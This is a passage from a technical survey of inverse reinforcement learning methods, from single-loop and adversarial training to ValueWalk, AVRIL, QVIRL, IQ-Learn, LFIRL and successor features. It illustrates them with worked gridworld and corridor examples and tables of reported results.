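$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

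The reward update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the modelled agent and lowers it where the agent goes more often. Computing this update exactly requires the finished policy π_θ. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the previous policy by one step, sample one trajectory from the improved policy and one from the expert, use the difference to update the reward, and repeat. The improvement step estimates the previous policy's action values under the current reward, then makes actions with higher values exponentially more likely.

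The shortcut works only if the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward. Suppose the reward for cell 3 of the corridor is already correct, and the expert spends 90% of the time there. If the policy still spends only 60% of its time there, the update raises the reward when it should leave it unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore let the policy change on a faster timescale than the reward. They prove that the method comes within ε of a stationary point, where the slope is zero, after on the order of 1/ε² updates to each of the policy and the reward. For a linear reward, any stationary point is the best solution, because the problem then has the same answer as maximum entropy IRL. With a neural network reward, the method can stop at a poor solution.

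On continuous control problems, even one policy improvement is approximate. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) uses estimated action values, which it acknowledges can make the reward gradient very coarse. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) proves guarantees for the recovered reward using one approximate policy update per reward step and a finite expected number of simulator samples. Other methods, including *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), have no planning loop.

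### Sampling and adversarial training

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the normalising constant of the maximum entropy model from samples. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the estimate. Written with rewards instead of costs, it is

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

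where the M trajectories τ come from a sampling policy and q(τ) is the probability that this policy produces τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some trajectories more often than others.

The estimate can be far off if the samples miss the best trajectories. If a candidate gives a very high reward to just one of the million or so possible 20-step walks in the corridor, 1,000 uniformly random walks will miss it 99.9% of the time. The estimate of Z will then be too low, making the candidate appear to explain the demonstrations better than it does. Guided cost learning therefore trains the sampling policy on the current reward, so it produces more high-reward trajectories as the search proceeds. Ghanem and colleagues replace this objective with an upper bound that their program can update as each new demonstration arrives.

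Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert has the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the learner's current policy. The function f serves as the reward, and the policy and the classifier improve in turn. Neither has to finish before the other changes.

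Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every step, which makes f(s, a) equal to log π(a | s). In cell 2 of the corridor, the Boltzmann expert steps right with probability 0.85, so f is −0.17 for right and −1.88 for left. This again penalizes stepping left but gives no information about cell 3. AIRL addresses this by writing f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the environment-dependent part and leave g as a reward that depends only on the state.

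Whether this separation succeeds depends on the environment and on how the policy learns. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies when AIRL recovers a disentangled reward, one that produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. It favours combining two reinforcement learning algorithms, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) inside AIRL and soft actor-critic (SAC) alongside it. Zeng and colleagues warn that adversarial training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, and that the rewards it learns often depend too heavily on the current policy and environment to be useful for new tasks.

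### Starting from the expert's states

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a binary tree in which only the leftmost leaf has a reward and the expert always goes left. During the search for a reward, a candidate may also put a bonus on another leaf. With 20 levels, the learner may have to try about a million leaves to find that bonus, and the next candidate may put it on a different leaf.

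Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that this problem can make the number of interactions standard IRL needs grow exponentially with the horizon. In some environments with A actions and a horizon of T steps, standard methods need on the order of Aᵀ interactions to learn a policy whose value is within half the optimal policy's value of the expert's. The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, and a simulator that can start in any state can put the learner directly into those states, so it doesn't have to search for them.

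One of their algorithms, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. For step t, it places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step, tries a random action, and then follows the policies learned for later steps. It then chooses the policy for step t that does best against the least favourable reward in the class. Each step needs at most on the order of T³A²/ε² interactions for an error of ε, times a term that grows logarithmically with the number of policies and rewards. Doubling the horizon multiplies the total bound over all T steps by 16, whereas with two actions, doubling it from 20 to 40 multiplies Aᵀ by about a million.

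Separate policies for each step become hard to manage over long horizons. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) instead learns a single policy by starting from expert states at random times, and each of its iterations has a similar polynomial bound.

The drawback is that small errors can compound. One early mistake can take the learner to states that the expert never visited and where the learner has had no training. If the average training error is ε, the final policy can fall short of the expert by as much as εT². Swamy and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which is the total reward of an expert that earns 1 per step. If the shortfall grew only in proportion to T, the bound would be 1.

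Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, has the same worst case as MMDP and needs no simulator. MMDP can still do better because it accounts for later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe a grid with three rows in which the expert stays in the middle and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes moves down by mistake. Behaviour cloning still goes straight on the first step, as the expert does. MMDP simulates the rest of the episode and chooses to move up first, so a mistaken move down leads only to the middle row and does no harm.

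Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, starts from an expert state with probability α and from an ordinary starting state otherwise. With α = 1 it is NRMM. With α = 0 it is close to standard IRL, which can take exponentially long to explore but whose errors grow only in proportion to T. FILTER's performance gap is at most the smaller of the two methods' bounds, each of which depends on its own training error. They could not prove much about how quickly a mixture reduces those errors.

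In experiments with 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found good policies much faster than a strong standard method in four of five environments. Starting from expert states half the time worked best for simulated walking robots, and always doing so worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

These guarantees apply to the learner's policy and do not establish that the reward is correct. A learner that always starts near the expert's path may never find a stray bonus elsewhere in the tree, so the search leaves the bonus in place. The learner can then match the expert even though the reward still contains the bonus, which another agent trained on this reward may find.

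### Using demonstrations when resets are impossible

Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can place a real robot in the middle of a backflip. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) instead gives the expert's steps to the learning algorithm as data. The algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains two networks on them, one that estimates action values and one that chooses actions. Half of each training batch comes from the expert.

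They also use the expert's next action to estimate a state's value. If the learner's chosen action has an estimated value of 8 and the expert's has 10, their formula gives the state a value of log(e⁸ + e¹⁰) = 10.13 when the entropy weight is 1. A weak policy therefore lowers the value estimates much less. The table shows how many iterations maximum entropy IRL needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance on four simulated robots.

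| Robot | Standard | Expert steps in buffer | Expert's next action as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Each iteration takes 15,000 simulator steps, including 10,000 for updating the reward. The total for Hopper therefore fell from about 1.9 million steps to 105,000. For the other three robots, it fell by a factor of two to four.

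A learner with expert data in its buffer still explores every branch of the tree, because it has to discover that the branches the expert didn't take are bad. Wu and colleagues instead use offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from recorded data and assign low values to actions that the data does not support. They still run the learner in the environment between updates so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. In a small maze with a simulated four-legged robot, this method reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 21% for SAC with expert data in its buffer.

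The number of iterations needed depends heavily on the choice of offline algorithm. On HalfCheetah, SAC with expert data took 92 iterations to reach 90% of expert performance and stay there. The offline algorithms conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning took 48 and 180. A learner that avoids unfamiliar actions may also fail to find actions that the candidate reward wrongly favors. Wu and colleagues note that staying close to the demonstrations may be the wrong approach if the learner's body cannot reproduce the expert's movements.

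### The cost of a more exact outer step

The single-loop method treats its unfinished policy as if it were optimal. A hypergradient instead measures how a small change in the reward would change the trained policy's parameters, and how that would change the fit to the demonstrations. Computing it involves the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per policy parameter, which soon becomes too large to store as the number of parameters grows.

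*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the policy is exactly optimal, this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The program can estimate the Fisher matrix from sampled steps and keep only a compressed version, called a sketch. The hypergradient and the simpler formula of Zeng and colleagues also give the same slope when the policy is exactly optimal, so what matters in practice is how well each works with an imperfect policy.

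Sevriukov and colleagues compared the methods on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem. Each method had 24 hours for training. They then trained a policy from scratch on each learned reward and measured the policy's return under the true reward. The rank correlation measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of trajectories matches the true reward's.

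| Task | Method | Seconds per outer iteration | True return of new policy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Single loop | 510 | 500 | 0.892 |
| CartPole | Full Fisher matrix | 1,464 | 500 | 0.901 |
| CartPole | Sketch | 1,132 | 500 | 0.870 |
| LQR | Single loop | 54 | −25.4 | 0.908 |
| LQR | Full Fisher matrix | 1,038 | −36.8 | 0.953 |
| LQR | Sketch | 996 to 1,317 | −28.6 | 0.972 |

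On LQR, an iteration with the full Fisher matrix takes 19 times as long as a single-loop iteration, so 24 hours allows about 83 reward updates instead of 1,600. The extra time goes to more thorough policy training in each iteration as well as the more exact outer step. The sketch saves memory on LQR but little time.

The extra computation for hypergradients had mixed results. On CartPole, all three rewards produced perfect policies. On LQR, the single-loop reward produced the best policy, but the hypergradient rewards ranked trajectories more accurately. These two small tasks give little reason to compute hypergradients if the main goal is good behaviour in the same environment.

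### Testing whether the inner loop did enough

The clearest symptom of an under-solved inner loop is a reward that works for the policy trained alongside it but fails for a new one. *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed to produce optimal agents when a new policy was trained from scratch, even in the environment the demonstrations came from. The original policy had learned from a long series of rewards. The final reward only had to correct the remaining differences between that policy and the expert, so it may give little guidance to a policy that starts with random actions.

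A quick first check is to freeze the reward and keep training the existing policy. If the policy's total learned reward keeps rising, the inner loop had not finished. If its behaviour also moves away from the expert's, the reward looked good only because the policy had not yet fully optimised it.

A stronger check is to train several new policies from different random seeds and compare each with held-out demonstrations. *IR³* (2026) calls its version of this test forward verification. It reconstructed the reward behind a fine-tuned language model and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy recovered 96–99% of the original model's improvement. A high correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards would not have been enough, because they could still differ where it matters most for training.

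The new policies should also train for longer than the policy did during the reward search. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. Policies trained with new seeds were nearly optimal in all three, but performance on glucose monitoring declined when training lasted much longer. The paper recommends using the same number of training steps as during reward learning, which may preserve good behaviour. But a reward that works only with a particular amount of training describes the expert's values poorly.

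Retraining with reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward is correct. Training with the same settings on a simple hand-written reward helps to show whether the training procedure is at fault. Some correct rewards are also slow to learn from, so *EvIL* searches for a potential-based shaping function that speeds up retraining.

These checks take little time compared with the search. At ten minutes per simulator run, as in the earlier estimate, running five new policies takes 50 minutes, or 0.5% of a week's budget. Running each one three times as long takes two and a half hours.

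## Searching over action values instead of rewards

Most of the methods so far start with a candidate reward and work towards its action values. The opposite direction takes far less computation. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

A program that already has a table of action values can evaluate the right-hand side directly. In the three-cell corridor, value iteration needed 66 sweeps to fill in the table. Recovering the rewards from it takes six subtractions:

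| Cell | Action | Q\* | 0.9 × best value in next cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 8.10 | 8.10 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 9.10 | 8.10 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1 |

The same subtractions also work on a table of action values that no planner produced. Suppose someone raises the value of stepping right from cell 2 to 9.5. The subtractions then give a reward of 0.5 for that step, −0.45 for stepping right from cell 1 and 0.55 for stepping left from cell 3. A planner given these rewards would produce exactly the altered table. With discounting, there is a one-to-one correspondence between tables of action values and rewards, so a search over tables can reach all the rewards that a search over rewards can, without planning for any of them.

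On the 12 × 12 grid, recovering a reward takes 82,944 multiplications, as many as one sweep of value iteration, while planning from scratch took 135 sweeps.

### ValueWalk

Bajgar and colleagues built their 2024 method, ValueWalk, on this asymmetry. It is a random walk like PolicyWalk, but it moves through action values. Each step works as follows:

1. Propose a new table of action values, Q.
2. Recover the reward R that belongs to Q.
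3. Compute the probability of the demonstrations from Q, using the Boltzmann formula.
4. Multiply this by the prior probability of R and by a correction factor.
5. Accept or reject Q and R together.

Unlike PolicyWalk, ValueWalk never runs a planner.

If the reward depends only on the state, the corridor has three unknown rewards but six action values, and most tables would imply rewards that differ between actions. The walk should then move through the state values V, with

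$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The corridor's state values of 8.1, 9 and 10 convert back to the rewards 0, 0 and 1. Bajgar and colleagues used this version for their gridworlds.

The correction factor is necessary because the prior is a density over rewards, while the walk moves through values. Take a single state with one action that leads back to it. The reward is then 0.1 times the value, so a range of rewards 1 unit wide corresponds to a range of values 10 units wide, and the density has to be a tenth as high. In general,

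$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\, \det(I - \gamma P_Q)$$

where P_Q holds the transition probabilities when the agent takes the best actions according to Q. With state values in the corridor, the determinant is 0.1 if the best policy is "always step right". If cell 2 has the highest reward, the agent can't stand still there, and its best policy may be to shuttle between cells 1 and 2. The determinant is then 0.19. Leaving it out would make rewards that favour always stepping right 1.9 times too likely compared with rewards that favour shuttling. The program can store the determinant until the best policy changes. In practice, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference in the samples when they left it out.

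Because every step is a simple formula, the program can also compute the posterior's gradient, which is how the posterior changes with each action value. ValueWalk replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation so that the gradient exists everywhere. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to propose better moves. It treats the current table as a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable tables lie lower, and proposes a point on the ball's path. This point can be far from the start and still be probable, so successive samples are less correlated than in a walk with small random steps.

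### Seconds per effective sample

Bajgar and colleagues timed the samplers on three sizes of gridworld. The smallest has a goal with a reward of 10 in one corner, a hazard with a reward of −30 next to it, and a reward of −1 everywhere else. Its demonstrations contain 50 steps. They also ran PolicyWalk with HMC proposals, to separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of searching over values. The table shows seconds per effective sample, and its last column converts the times for the largest grid.

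| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states | 1,000 effective samples with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 | 68 hours |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 | 5 hours |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 13 minutes |

Gradients make PolicyWalk 13 times as fast with 144 states but hardly help with nine. Searching over values gives another factor of 24 with 144 states and a factor of four with nine. The speedup did not reduce accuracy on the smallest grid, where statistical tests found no significant difference between the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk samples for any of the nine rewards.

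Extrapolating the ValueWalk running times to thousands of states would be risky. The time barely rises from 36 to 144 states, even though the transition matrix has 16 times as many entries, so fixed software overhead probably accounts for much of the time at these sizes.

The grids also suit ValueWalk because each state has its own reward. If 144 states instead share three reward parameters, almost every table of action values implies a reward that those parameters cannot produce. For this reason, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk in a structured environment and ValueWalk where every state had a different random reward.

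For continuous states, a small neural network replaces the table, and the walk moves through the network's weights. The program recovers rewards at a chosen set of states and actions and evaluates the prior on those rewards. On three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), each run took 2 to 19 hours, even though the largest network had only two layers of 24 units.

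### AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the action values

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) had already removed the planner from Bayesian IRL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their experiments use the family of normal distributions.

AVRIL trains two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward, written q_φ, and the other gives a single estimate of the action values, Q_θ. Training maximises the total of

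$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)$$

over the recorded steps. The first term fits the expert's actions. The second measures how far the reward distribution is from the prior p and keeps the two close. The third makes the reward that the action values imply a likely one under q_φ, and λ sets how strictly.

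Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL converges in 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks where ValueWalk takes 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL also needs no simulator, which matters in medicine because nobody can test half-trained policies on patients. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records, where it matched 75.4% of doctors' combined decisions about ventilation and antibiotics, compared with 70.0% for behaviour cloning. A new policy trained on the learned reward matched 71.8%. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rises as blood oxygen falls, which makes medical sense. These results support AVRIL as a way to imitate doctors, but the records contain no true reward to compare with the learned distribution.

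In the nine-cell gridworld, where the true reward is known, AVRIL's distribution is so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard are extremely unlikely under it. This is because AVRIL settles on one table of action values. In the corridor, the Bellman equation then fixes all six rewards, but many tables fit the demonstrations, and each implies different rewards. AVRIL leaves out this uncertainty, so the width of its distribution depends heavily on λ. In a similar grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to almost zero in eight of nine states, while λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

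AVRIL also misses the hazard. The expert walks around it, so the demonstrations contain no steps from that cell. Without a model of the dynamics, AVRIL cannot infer that the expert could have taken a shorter route through the cell, and it gives the cell about the same reward as most others. Adding a model fixes this. ValueWalk would also miss the hazard without a model, so AVRIL misses it because it lacks a model, and its single table explains only the narrowness.

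### Keeping the uncertainty without the sampling

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined AVRIL's variational approach with a full distribution over action values. Their method, QVIRL, trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, plus a short list of numbers for computing the correlations between action values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the demonstrations can determine the difference between two action values quite precisely while both remain very uncertain.

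One step of the Bellman equation turns this distribution into one over rewards. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations each. They chose AVRIL's λ to make its distribution as close as possible to ValueWalk's. An accurate 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. The last column gives the score of a policy trained on the average reward, where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100.

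| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

QVIRL is less accurate than ValueWalk about unlikely rewards. When the aim was to do well in the worst 10% of cases under the true posterior, policies based on QVIRL scored 50 and policies based on ValueWalk scored 62. But QVIRL can learn from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 on the Atari game Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't estimate uncertainty.

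All three methods need a value for β, the expert's assumed reliability. In gridworld tests of QVIRL, setting β slightly too low did less harm than setting it too high.

### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, applied the same inversion to maximum entropy IRL. For given action values, the best policy is available at once, because it takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The inner loop disappears, and the program only has to maximise

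$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi(r_Q(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

Here V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)] is the reward that Q implies. The first term raises the reward on the expert's steps. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which stops the program from assigning high values everywhere. One choice is φ(x) = x − αx², which penalises large rewards.

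When the action values are stored as a separate number for every state and action, J is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a peak lower than the highest one. This guarantee doesn't hold when a neural network represents the action values. IQ-Learn became popular partly because adding it to a standard reinforcement learning program takes fewer than 15 lines of code. It returns only one set of action values and doesn't measure how many others would fit.

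### Recovering action values from a diffusion policy

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, V(s) becomes an integral that is hard to compute. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026) describes a method that avoids alternating between reward and policy in this setting. It starts with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the expert's. To do this, the network learns the score, the direction in which a small change to an action makes it more typical of the expert.

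In the maximum entropy model, the log-probability of an action is (Q(s, a) − V(s))/ε, where ε sets how random the expert is. V(s) does not depend on the action, so the score equals the slope of Q with respect to the action, divided by ε. For example, suppose that in some state the expert's steering angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2° and a standard deviation of 1°, and that ε = 1. The score at angle a is 2 − a, and so Q must be −(a − 2)²/2 plus an unknown number b. The method, LFIRL, has three stages:

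1. Train a network for Q whose slopes match the score and which gives the expert's actions slightly higher values than nearby ones. Then estimate V from it.
2. Find the unknown offset b(s) for each state and estimate V again.
3. Compute the reward Q(s, a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step and train a reward network on the results.

Each stage runs once and uses the finished output of the stage before.

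The familiar ambiguity enters in the second stage. Adding an offset b(s) to every action value changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −b, so the demonstrations can't determine b. LFIRL chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give zero value to states where the task has ended. This preference is an assumption about what rewards look like, though a reasonable one, and leaving out the offsets made the results worse on every task tested.

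LFIRL also assumes that the expert follows the maximum entropy model and that the diffusion policy has learned the score accurately. It needs recorded steps from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations. Its results got worse with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because it had fewer expert actions to constrain its estimate of Q.

The experiments covered mazes, a simulated kitchen and two manipulation tasks. LFIRL's reported speedup over the fastest competing method is two to three times, including the time to train the diffusion policy. It ranges from 1.7 times on the largest maze (1.80 hours against 3.05) to 3.2 times on the smallest (0.43 hours against 1.38). IQ-Learn took 7 to 15 hours, and the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues took 9.5 to 18.5. LFIRL returns a reward but no usable policy, so anyone who wants a policy still has to train one.

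LFIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the single-loop method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. LFIRL had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks. Correlation is a rather strict test here, because rewards that differ only by shaping can have a low correlation. In the corridor, the true reward and the shaped version that penalises stepping left produce the same behaviour, but their correlation over the six state-action pairs is 0.13. LFIRL's advantage may therefore come partly from offsets that happen to suit the way designers write rewards.

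### Convex formulations for small and linear problems

An even simpler way to avoid repeated planning works in small, known environments. If the expert's whole policy is available, Ng and Russell's optimality conditions are linear in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) turns Ng and Russell's method into a short program for a standard solver. The program still favors rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and it uses a penalty to keep most rewards at zero. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is a global one and the result does not depend on the starting point.

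On a 16 × 16 gridworld, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert in 94% of states. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional.

The method has trouble with inconsistent experts. An expert who visits several goals in turn may step left from a cell on the way to one goal and right from the same cell on the way to another. Often the only reward that makes both choices optimal is zero everywhere, so the solver returns that. Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the demonstrations where the goal changes and solving for a separate reward in each part. A penalty that is too large also makes the reward zero everywhere, so their program searches for a penalty just below that level.

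Many systems in control engineering have linear dynamics, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, and a cost that is quadratic in the state x and the control u. The expert applies a feedback rule u = Kx. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) uses the fact that, once K is known, the equations linking it to the cost are linear in the unknowns.

A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. Let A = B = 1, and let the cost per step be qx² + u². The expert is observed to always apply u = −0.5x, which halves x at every step. If px² is the total cost from x onward, optimality requires 0.5 = p/(1 + p), so p = 1. This total must equal the cost of the current step plus the total cost from x/2 onward, which gives 1 = q + 0.25 + 0.25, so q = 0.5. The calculation finds q without searching over costs or planning repeatedly.

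The same example shows how a standard reward class can be too small. An expert who applies u = −1.5x overshoots but still brings x to zero, because x changes to −0.5x at each step. For this control to be optimal, p/(1 + p) would have to equal 1.5, so p would have to be −3, which is impossible for a cost that is never negative. Changing the weight on u² doesn't help. Nguyen and Dao therefore add a term that multiplies the state by the control. They also replace the unknown A and B with quantities estimated from recorded data. In simulations of a power system, they recovered the expert's behaviour accurately.

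### Do errors in the dynamics spoil the recovered reward?

One objection to searching over action values is that they combine what the expert wants with how the world works. A mistake about the dynamics could end up in the reward, which might then fail in a new environment.

Mistakes about the effects of actions end up in the computed reward. Suppose that stepping right from cell 2 of the corridor fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. The value of that step falls from 9 to 8.90. A program that has this correct value but assumes the step always succeeds will compute a reward of 8.90 − 9 = −0.10, which would wrongly imply that the expert slightly dislikes the step.

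PolicyWalk also needs the transition probabilities, though, and if the model is wrong, it computes the wrong action values for every candidate reward. Bajgar and colleagues proved that ValueWalk samples from the true posterior over rewards, which is also PolicyWalk's target, so the two methods converge to the same wrong answer when given the same wrong model. If the dynamics are uncertain, ValueWalk can sample the transition probabilities along with the action values, which carries the uncertainty over to the reward but adds many more unknowns.

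Programs that have only recorded steps usually replace the average over next states with the one next state in the record. With the unreliable step in cell 2, nine records in ten imply a reward of −0.10 and one in ten implies 0.89. The average of these rewards is correct, but a program with only a few records may infer a reward far from it. This problem does not arise in deterministic environments.

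Approximation errors strengthen the objection, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers magnifies small errors. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, action values are around 100. If a network's estimate is 1% too high in one state and 1% too low in the next, the implied reward is 101 − 0.99 × 99 = 2.99, three times the true value. A prior over rewards helps by making tables with implausible rewards unlikely, but a network that predicts the expert's actions well may still imply poor rewards.

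Action values don't transfer to new environments. If someone swaps the corridor's controls, the old table gives the wrong button. To get the new action values, we have to recover the reward first and then make one planning call in the new environment. The recovered reward may be wrong because of the ambiguity caused by shaping, which affects searches over rewards just as much.

Restricting the reward to depend on the state alone can remove this ambiguity. In the corridor, adding a constant is the only shaping that keeps such a reward independent of the action, so the reward that penalises stepping left is ruled out. Chan and van der Schaar also point to state-only rewards as the way to separate preferences from dynamics. The restriction is a mistake if the expert cares about the actions themselves, for example because steering burns fuel.

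Searching over values also makes it easy to test the effect of the dynamics. The probability of the demonstrations depends only on the action values, so a second transition model changes only the recovered rewards and their prior probability. For 5,000 saved tables on the 144-state grid, recovering the rewards again takes about 415 million multiplications, or less than half a second at a billion per second. The program can then reweight the samples by the change in prior probability, including the determinant. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the two models differ too much for reweighting, and the sampler has to run again with the new model.

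## Planning once and reusing the result for many rewards

A search over rewards usually discards each plan after scoring the candidate. If many candidates or many experts share an environment, a program can do a large computation in advance and reuse the result. PolicyWalk does this on a small scale with its stored inverse matrix. Successor features extend the idea to a library of policies.

### Successor features

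Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, R(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw. The features φ describe a step, and the weights w describe how much the expert cares about each feature. The action values of a policy π are then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\big] = w^\top\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_0 + \gamma \phi_1 + \gamma^2 \phi_2 + \cdots\big] = w^\top \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

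where R₀ and φ₀ are the reward and features of the first step, which takes action a in state s, and the later steps follow π. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation. What remains, ψ, is the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto and colleagues named these totals successor features in 2017, building on a 1993 idea of Peter Dayan's. They obey the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with features in place of the reward, so a program can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

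In the three-cell corridor, let the first feature count steps that begin in cell 1 and the second count steps that begin in cell 3. An agent that starts in cell 2 and always steps left has totals of (9, 0), and one that always steps right has (0, 9). Three candidate weight vectors give these values:

| Weights | Always left | Always right | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
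| (1, 0.5) | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | −9 | −9 | −4.74 |

Each score takes two multiplications and an addition. The third candidate penalizes both ends of the corridor, so its best policy is to move back and forth between cell 2 and a neighbour, which neither stored policy does. Successor features let the program evaluate stored policies, but they do not find the best policy for a new reward.

### Generalized policy improvement

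Generalized policy improvement partly fills this gap by combining the stored policies:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

For each action, the program finds the stored policy that would do best afterwards, then takes the action with the highest resulting value. If the successor features are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

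For the weights (−1, −1), the best value in cell 1 is −9.10 for stepping right and −9.19 for stepping left, so the agent steps right. By symmetry, it steps left in cell 3. The combined policy therefore shuttles, which is optimal.

The method can still fail if the library is too small. Suppose it contains only "always step right" and the candidate rewards cell 1. In cell 3 both actions have a value of 0, because the stored policy never leads to cell 1 from there. The agent may stay in cell 3 forever, although walking to cell 1 is worth 8.1.

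Reward inference also requires accurate differences between action values. For the weights (−1, −1), the true values of the two actions in cell 1 differ by 0.47, but the library's values differ by only 0.09. With β = 1, the probability of stepping right is therefore 0.52 with the library's values instead of 0.62. Computing the successor features of the combined policy and adding them to the library corrects this error.

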